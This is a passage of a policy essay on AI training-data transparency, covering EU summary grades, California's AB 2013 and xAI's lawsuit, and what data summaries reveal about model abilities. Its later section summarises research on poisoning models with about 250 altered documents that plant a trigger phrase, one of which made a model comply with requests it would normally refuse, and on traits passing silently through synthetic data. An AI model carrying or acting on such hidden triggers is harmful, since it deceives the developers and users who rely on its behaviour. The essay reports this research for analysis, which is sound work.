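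The grading also counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more. A summary that contained everything the law requires and nothing else would therefore lose marks, so a C is not by itself evidence of a breach.

The paper describes a summary's overall score as the average of its section scores, but the published totals don't match this. SmolLM3's five section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but its published total is 86%. Bielik's six average 83%, but its total is 71%. Plain averages would reverse their order. The published totals probably give more influence to longer sections and heavily weighted questions. The transparency ranking is the same either way, with Apertus first and Phi-4 far below the rest. I wouldn't read much into a gap of half a grade.

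The researchers had only the documents and couldn't inspect any training data, so none of the scores, including the one called correctness, measure whether the disclosures are true. The researchers could tell that Hugging Face had put an answer in the wrong field, but not whether a provider had named a dataset it never used.

### From no summaries to eighty

The leading laboratories were slow to publish anything in the required form. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that GPT-5's documentation covered training data in a single sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Google and Mistral each published roughly a paragraph on training data for their new models that autumn. All three companies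 had signed the Code of Practice, and Open Future suspected them of waiting for someone else to go first.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They report that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month they were working on understanding the requirements, and that Mistral didn't respond. The researchers also wrote to the four providers whose summaries they had found. Only the Apertus team replied, and it accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account.

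The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept count of the summaries since then. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had all published summaries by then. The timing is consistent with the suspicion that they had been waiting for enforcement, but companies often finish paperwork close to a deadline for ordinary reasons.

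By early December the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. The number of summaries had doubled since August, but the number of models without one had more than doubled, so summaries fell from 66% of the combined total to 63%. Some of the new summaries cover models that don't need one until August 2027, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023.

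The figure of 46 is a preliminary judgement and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because one summary may lawfully cover several versions of a model. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it wasn't sure whether Sol needed its own. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 and tends to publish one document for a whole family of models, so it might argue that some of the 14 are already covered. The figure could be too low because the tracker's lists contain no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, although the lab named both in August as makers of notable new models. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too.

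The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The French company Pleias has the best grades, an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, for its models Baguettotron and Monad. Phi-4 is still last. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI has more than a C+ for transparency, and all six of OpenAI's graded summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Company size doesn't fully explain these grades, since NVIDIA, one of the most valuable companies in the world, has a B for transparency for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. Bria AI has a B+ and an A+ for its model FIBO but no summary that the lab could find for FIBO 1.5.

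In an August review, the AI Accountability Lab found the same faults in many summaries. The lab had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the lab found some others more or less by accident. Most providers named Common Crawl, an archive released in periodic editions, without giving the edition. A publisher that knew the edition could look up which of its pages were in it.

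No provider had named the websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, hadn't identified their crawlers. A publisher can't block a crawler whose name it doesn't know. The lab also objected to hedged wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" take a given step to filter out illegal content. The summary for xAI's Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, even though the template's guidance lists such material as an example of illegal content.

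Disputed sources were missing too. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it scraped users' comments to train Claude, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. A company has an obvious reason not to name a site that is suing it. A full list of domains could hurt providers, and help rightsholders, more than a full answer in any other field.

Open Future believes that the major developers all train on essentially the same public material, namely everything they can get. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical, and naming the domains would reveal no competitive secret. This is plausible and would be easy to test by comparing at least two completed lists, but the blank lists leave the question open.

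### The first disclosures in California

OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a document for California's AB 2013 when the law took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), OpenAI wrote a short summary that touches on all twelve required items, while Anthropic addressed each one in more detail. Neither company named any datasets.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their training data in broad categories: public information, non-public data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI disclosed that its datasets include public domain data and "data that may be protected by copyright", and Anthropic disclosed essentially the same. Both wrote that their data may contain personal information. Anthropic added that it collects this information "incidentally" and uses tools to obscure sensitive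 data. Goodwin suspects this addition is meant to head off closer scrutiny of Anthropic's privacy practices. Anthropic also disclosed that it gathers public web pages with a crawler, while OpenAI did not say how it collects them.

California's item on sources could require more than the EU's rules do, but OpenAI has disclosed less in California. Its European form names Common Crawl, GPTBot and three of the models that generated its synthetic data. The EU's template probably explains the difference. It has a box for the crawler's name, so a provider must fill it in or leave an obvious gap, whereas a provider writing its own "high-level summary" can stay general throughout. Goodwin applies that phrase to each of the twelve items and thinks other developers may copy the summaries from the first two companies to publish. If they do, those summaries will become the standard in practice.

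### Can rightsholders use any of this?

A newspaper that reads the summary for GPT-6 Astra can block GPTBot, check its server logs and search Common Crawl for its own pages. But finding its pages in Common Crawl wouldn't be enough to show a court that the model was trained on them.

The Hungarian publisher Like Company has run into this problem in the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. It runs several websites, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. Like Company sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and had reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The claim relies on press publishers' right under EU law over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

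*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and the worries of local critics, none of which was in the article. This answer is poor evidence that Gemini was trained on the article, because a model that had never seen it could also have invented the pool. Word-for-word repetition would be better evidence, since a model that repeats an article exactly has probably seen the text before. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that such systems can't completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles.

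On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court's judges, recommended that they decline to answer the Hungarian court's two questions about training. He finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he considers that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The questions were therefore hypothetical. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had already called the reference to the court "factually murky".

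Szpunar accepted much more readily that Gemini had used the articles in its answers, treating this as a reasonable presumption. An outsider can watch a chatbot fetch and summarise a page, but only the provider can see what went into training. A training-data summary is supposed to give outsiders some of that information.

The models in the Like Company case date from before August 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to publish their training data summaries, which is too late to help the company. Even a summary that fully followed the template might not have named a small regional site.

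The opinion also affects which parts of a summary are useful. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical but addressed them anyway. He believes that EU law generally allows developers to train language models on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If the judges agree, a publisher won't win a case just by proving that a model learned from its article, and will also want to show that the developer ignored its opt-out or had no lawful access. The fields on crawler names, crawling dates and opt-out signals would then matter more than a list of datasets. OpenAI's answers are fairly specific about crawler names and opt-out signals but confusing about the dates.

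Szpunar proposes a stricter test for answers that draw on live web pages. A chatbot's provider may infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot gets round a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. He doubts that the dolphin example meets this test, and the judges may disagree with him on all of these points. He considers this part of the dispute the relevant one, but training-data summaries don't help to resolve it, because the template leaves out pages that a finished model only looks up.

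## Trade secrets and free speech as limits on disclosure

OpenAI named no websites on its European form and no datasets in its Californian summary. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to withhold such details. In the United States, they can also argue that the Constitution entitles them to do so. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, is making this argument in a lawsuit against California's AB 2013. The company has since become SpaceXAI.

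### Why companies resist detail

The commercial reason for secrecy is that rivals can copy a list of sources much more easily than they can work out which sources are worth having. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of a model for legal work. Every developer will think of using the courts' own websites, but one may also have found better material on the free legal website Justia or compiled a private collection of briefs on common legal questions. If it has to name these sources, its competitors can get the same material. xAI argues that the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are valuable for similar reasons.

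The trade secret argument is much stronger against requiring a full list of sources than against requiring a general summary. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a clever rule for doing so. The argument is also stronger for unusual private sources than for the public web, where Open Future suspects all the big developers collect the same pages. xAI concedes in its own complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

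Companies also have reason to fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. American courts haven't settled when training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful, so a developer that believes it did nothing wrong could still spend years in court with any owner who finds their website on its list. A competitor that used the same websites but described them more vaguely might avoid being sued. But the EU requires summaries partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so a well-founded lawsuit is a sign that a summary has served its purpose. The obvious remedy for the unfairness to more open companies is to require their competitors to be equally specific.

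xAI also says that complying would require it to find, catalogue and summarise datasets for every model it has released, and that this is more burdensome for older models. The complaint is fair for a model from 2023 whose developer had no reason to keep such records, but it is less convincing for new models, because developers can log their sources as they collect them and AB 2013 accepts ranges and estimates for the amount of data.

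### What xAI claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI published a limited disclosure as a precaution. It names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. xAI says this disclosure gives away no trade secrets but worries that California will find it insufficient. It has since published a summary for Grok under the EU's rules too, and nothing it states there can still be a secret in California.

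On 16 January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continues. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win.

xAI's first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI argues that publication destroys such property completely, because the right to keep others out is the whole point of a secret. It calls this an outright taking, which California could carry out only if it paid.

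xAI also has a fallback. Courts can find that a regulation amounts to a taking after weighing the economic harm, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property. xAI says it began investing in its data in early 2023, while AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024 and reaches back to models released since 2022.

Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a claim for an outright taking of trade secrets and doubts that xAI will be the first. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, much as it already requires makers of cleaning products and cookware to disclose chemicals. This argument is weaker for older models, because a company can no longer choose not to release them. Even so, Hattingh thinks xAI could hardly have relied on a tradition of protecting general summaries of AI training data,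 because no such tradition existed in 2023.

xAI's second claim is that California is compelling it to speak. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out, including plain facts. xAI adds that the law discriminates between viewpoints, because it exempts security, aviation and defence systems and because its supporters hoped to expose biased data. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak, since excusing a defence system from a duty doesn't obviously favour anybody's opinions.

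Finally, xAI claims that the law is too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary means "100 words or 100 pages". California's attorney general answered in February that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*.

### Why the judge let the law stand

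District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. But he rejected California's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), because the company had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state wouldn't rule out enforcement.

The trade-secret claim failed because xAI had described its industry in general and not its own datasets. It never alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may do better with specific evidence. Courts can let a company file such evidence under seal.

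Bernal wasn't persuaded by the vagueness claim either. The law follows "high-level summary" with a list of what to include, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent trouble.

xAI's free speech claim came closest to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing products. For example, somebody might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before asking it about an illness. The Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than other speech. He also found that the passage about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not from the law or any legislator. He concluded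 that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim but had not shown that it was likely to.

Bernal left room for xAI to prove later that general summaries do little for consumers. This is awkward for California because making the summaries more general makes it easier to show that they reveal no trade secrets, but harder to show that they help anyone. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in January are good evidence that general summaries reveal no trade secrets, but poor evidence that they are useful.

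xAI has the opposite difficulty, because it describes the same information as useless to consumers and a roadmap for competitors. Both could be true if only experts can interpret it. But researchers and journalists include experts, and Hattingh expects them to explain what they find to everyone else.

### How strictly courts examine a disclosure law

American courts test laws about speech at different levels of strictness, known as levels of scrutiny. The level often decides the case.

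| Level | What the state must show | Who favours it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | The required statements are factual and uncontroversial, are reasonably related to a substantial interest, and don't impose an undue burden | California and its supporters |

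Few laws survive strict scrutiny. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. The court found the law likely unconstitutional. xAI says AB 2013 is similar. The comparison seems weak, because reporting how it treats extremism forces a company to take a position on what counts as extremism, and reporting that it used Common Crawl doesn't require any such judgment.

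The choice of test matters beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as well as disclosure laws unrelated to AI. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for suing, and an injunction can suspend a law for as long as the case lasts.

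Safety laws have some protection against trade-secret claims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt trade secrets, and Hattingh thinks the public interest in preventing mass deaths is easier to demonstrate than the public interest in data summaries. But the exemption doesn't protect these laws against compelled-speech claims, because companies must still publish the other required information.

California defends data summaries as information for customers, but a confidential incident report to Cal OES doesn't inform any customers. The Ninth Circuit has a separate rule for reports to the government, and applies strict scrutiny only if they require a political or ideological statement, according to *What you don't know can hurt you* in the newsletter Part of the Appeal. A report that a model escaped its test environment would probably not count as one.

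That rule comes from a 2025 decision that upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. Bernal also relied on the decision, and the Supreme Court may review it. The drug makers have asked the justices to decide which level of scrutiny applies to reporting requirements, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can expect to keep trade secrets at all (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). xAI filed a brief supporting the drug makers in March 2026. On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's view, which it does for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). If the drug makers win, a victory for California in the Ninth Circuit might not last.

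### The appeal

xAI appealed in March, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. In its opening brief xAI argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had called generally insufficient, and that he had speculated that the state might find a better one later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California replied in July that information to help people choose a product is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. It added that xAI had still not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

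Many outside groups support California. In a brief filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. According to the brief, xAI made the same comparison at the February hearing while arguing that its data were secret. A food label shows that a company can name its ingredients without giving away the recipe, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's California summaries are less specific than a food label.

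The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed test for accurate information about products, although the institute exists to defend free speech. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues on safety grounds that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. This argument supports a more demanding law than AB 2013, which requires little detail about data cleaning.

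xAI has had less company. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries and didn't sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed Oregon's law in the drug-price case, so some business groups share xAI's view of compelled disclosure. xAI has also gone to court against Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question matters for California's case because AB 2013 says a summary must include twelve listed items but is "not limited to" them. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November.

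The law remains in force during the appeal. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so if xAI loses, it can return to Bernal's court and try to prove its claims with evidence. The appeal judges' choice of test would guide courts in later cases, whichever side wins.

### AB 412 and lists of individual works

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their data came from. Another California bill, AB 412, would go much further by requiring them to identify the registered copyrighted works they used for training.

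Supporters say it gives creative workers some leverage against large technology companies. They believe copyright owners now lack good remedies. For example, the publisher Like Company couldn't show that Google had trained on its articles. An illustrator with no legal budget is even worse off, because she can't tell whether suing would be worth the cost.

In a June 2026 article republished on Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the information often doesn't exist. It says the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works that a developer could check its data against. Software companies can register code without revealing it, so a developer might have nothing to compare its data with. On the open web, a registered photograph may appear beside one that anyone may reuse, and a story posted in a forum may not name its author.

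The objection is convincing against a duty to produce a complete list. It is weaker when an owner supplies a work and asks whether it is in the training data, because the developer can search its stored data for matching text or images without a national register. The search would miss some altered copies, but it could give many owners an answer.

The foundation also warns that the bill would be harder on small developers, who might give up, than on large companies, which can hire compliance teams. The bill covers anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, including hobbyists who adapt an existing one. The foundation adds that copyright owners are already suing AI companies in federal court without difficulty, and that California shouldn't legislate while judges are still deciding what the law allows. Large publishers can sue without difficulty, but that doesn't help owners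 who can't find out whether they have a claim.

AB 412 stalled in 2025. Lawmakers took it up again in 2026 and added exemptions for universities and government bodies. In June it was before the state Senate's privacy committee.

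## What training data shows about a model's abilities and dangers

Someone with all of a provider's training data, its training code and enough computers could train a near-copy of the model and test what it can do. The public summary gives only a size band for each kind of data and some general descriptions. Judging some of the model's abilities and dangers depends on the missing detail, while for others even the full data would be hard to interpret.

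### From a size band to training compute

The size band for text is the EU form's closest measure of a model's scale, but models trained with very different amounts of compute can fall in the same band. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the band "more than 10 trillion tokens" implies at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that uses 5 billion parameters on each token, and at least 3 × 10^25 for one that uses 500 billion. The first figure is about 1/33 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the second is three times the threshold.

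A reader who knew how many parameters a model uses per token (its active parameters) could better judge whether its training passed 10^25 FLOP. Any model in the top band with more than about 167 billion active parameters must have passed that threshold, assuming it was trained on every token at least once. A model with 5 billion active parameters would need about 330 trillion tokens of pretraining, counting repeats, to reach it. That is roughly nine times the 36 trillion in one of the Commission's worked examples. But OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give a parameter count.

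A model in the middle band can still exceed the threshold. For example, training 200 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over it. The bands for images, audio and video are even harder to convert to compute, because the template counts images and hours, and the number of tokens these become depends on how the model processes them.

### Three summaries from OpenAI

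OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) differ only in the models' names and the following entries.

| Entry | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in the EU | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of the summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
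| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Latest data collected | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Crawling period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

The rest is the same almost word for word, including the answers on public datasets, licences, crawled websites, user data and filtering.

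GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ a lot in general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability, on which GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. The 90% uncertainty ranges for the two scores don't overlap. The units are arbitrary, but when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, another research group. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. If the five-point rule still held, GPT-5.5's time horizon would be about twice GPT-5.2's.

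GPT-6 Astra came out two days after the date of Epoch AI's data. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 53 on a different index, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. The gap in hacking ability is wider. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra exploited software flaws from the previous three months 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Sol. The models were unlikely to have seen these flaws in training. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, but Astra's training-data summary doesn't mention cybersecurity.

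These results compare Astra with Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Astra directly with GPT-5.5, using 37 sets of questions that the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, while GPT-5.5 came near the maximum on four.

These gains would have been hard to predict from the forms. The size bands for GPT-5.5 and Astra are identical. The change in the video band between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could mean a hundredfold increase or a few extra hours that pushed the total over the boundary. All three forms mention that experienced professionals created examples of office work, yet Artificial Analysis found Astra better than Sol on one test of such work and worse on another.

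The release date is the most useful entry for guessing a model's ability. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier, which predicts a gain of about 5.1 points in the 133 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The actual gain was 5.4. This isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI fitted its trend partly to the "Pro" versions of the same two models. The method also works only for companies at the frontier. Mistral released Medium 3.5 five days after GPT-5.5, but it scores only 142.5.

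OpenAI stopped crawling for Astra in May 2026 but collected some data until August, so the latest material must have come from other sources, such as users, contractors or other companies' datasets. For GPT-5.2, both dates are August 2025. This difference may mean that the later models had more data added late for post-training, but the forms don't give amounts, and OpenAI may just have filled in the dates more carefully.

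This comparison covers only OpenAI's forms, and OpenAI's answers are vague. If OpenAI had listed its top domains, readers could have seen which websites it added or dropped. Even a complete form would not have shown the data mixture.

### Removing hazardous biology

The forms don't describe a model's abilities. This omission matters because the details of training data have a large effect on what a model knows, at least about specialised subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents on biology topics that could be relevant to weapons.

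The researchers first listed suspicious terms and removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main dataset. The final phase of training used 50 billion tokens of selected material, which they filtered in two ways. For one model, they again removed every flagged document. For another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

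The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a public test of hazardous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not visibly drop. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining.

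Filtering has limits. A filtered model could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what filtering removed. The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions, which differ from real laboratory work. In other teams' studies, removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

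The EU template would not distinguish the filtered models from the unfiltered one. The researchers kept the number of training tokens equal by letting the filtered models see some text twice, and every model's data would fall in the template's middle size band even after filtering. The completed templates would also name the same public dataset. A reader who downloaded it would find the hazardous papers and might wrongly conclude that all the models had learned from them.

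The provider's description of how it selected part of the dataset might not correct that mistake. "Filtered for quality and safety", a phrase OpenAI uses in all three of its forms, would probably suffice as a description, and a provider could write it whether it had removed every paper on dangerous viruses or none. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

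### A few hundred documents

O'Brien and colleagues removed about one document in twelve, but far smaller changes can also alter a model's behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data, intending to make each model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

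Souly and colleagues found that 250 altered documents were enough to affect a model at every size they tried, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean altering far more documents to affect a larger model. In further experiments on existing models, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, or comply with requests it would normally refuse. Again, the number of altered documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

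More training on ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching effect, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards, so 250 documents may not be enough to affect a leading model. But the result shows that a source too small to notice can still affect a model.

The EU's rule for naming public datasets depends on that assumption. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If they formed a separate dataset, the provider would have to name it only if all its public text datasets totalled less than 14 million tokens, or roughly 140 books. No other field would reveal them. Full access to the data would help only someone who had some idea what to look for, and the provider itself may not know the documents are there.

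### Traits that pass through synthetic data

When training data was written by another model, a person could read every document and still not notice how it would change the behaviour of a model trained on it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, in an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing words and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. The student often came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people can't find the patterns responsible by inspecting the data, so researchers have to use the model itself.

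It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. To save money, many researchers use a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training. With no prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

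Nief and colleagues therefore consider this an unstable way for traits to spread. Their explanation may not cover the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service for outside customers works. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in models that anyone can download, but found it much stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), recent work has also found transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts cover many subjects.

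A trait can also survive several rounds of this kind of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl model had generated. They trained the next copy on the first copy's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The owl model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first copy did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model, before the owl training, never did in 300 attempts.

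When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift in the owl-loving direction, so a test of its answers without the prompt would have missed the trait. The study followed only three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. It also used LoRA, so Nief's objection applies.

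Synthetic data may pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones, such as a liking for owls. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic data for training AI agents and found lower scores on several safety tests after training. Both the model that wrote the data and the prompts it received affected which traits were passed on.

The template is more useful for synthetic data than for filtering or altered documents, because a provider must name the general-purpose models that generated the data. OpenAI's forms show that GPT-5.4 generated data for GPT-5.5, and that both generated data for Astra. If researchers discovered an unwanted trait in GPT-5.4, they would know to look for it in the other two. However, the form doesn't require providers to disclose the prompts or the amount of synthetic data, and OpenAI also used specialised models that it doesn't name.

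Knowing where synthetic data came from is not enough to predict its effect, because the same data can affect two models differently. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on text generated without a prompt, either by the same model or by another. Models gained most from their own text. Text from a closely related model helped more than text from a stronger model with different training, and gains were much smaller when the text came from another model family.

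In one set of experiments in the same study, training a model on its own text preserved or improved its test scores but cut word-for-word repetition of memorised passages by more than 95%. This is awkward for rightsholders, because a model may keep what it learned from a publisher's articles while losing the clearest sign that it was trained on them.

### Why a list of sources is becoming a weaker guide

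A list of sources is most informative about a model that learned mainly by imitating human-written text. Synthetic data makes the list harder to use, because readers have to trace the original sources through one or more earlier models. Astra's form points to GPT-5.5's, which points to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's form points to the o-series and the GPT-4 family, which predate the EU disclosure duty, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish summaries for them.

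Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the model generates much of its own training data as it attempts tasks. Two companies could start from the same text, reward their models for quite different things and still publish the same list of sources.

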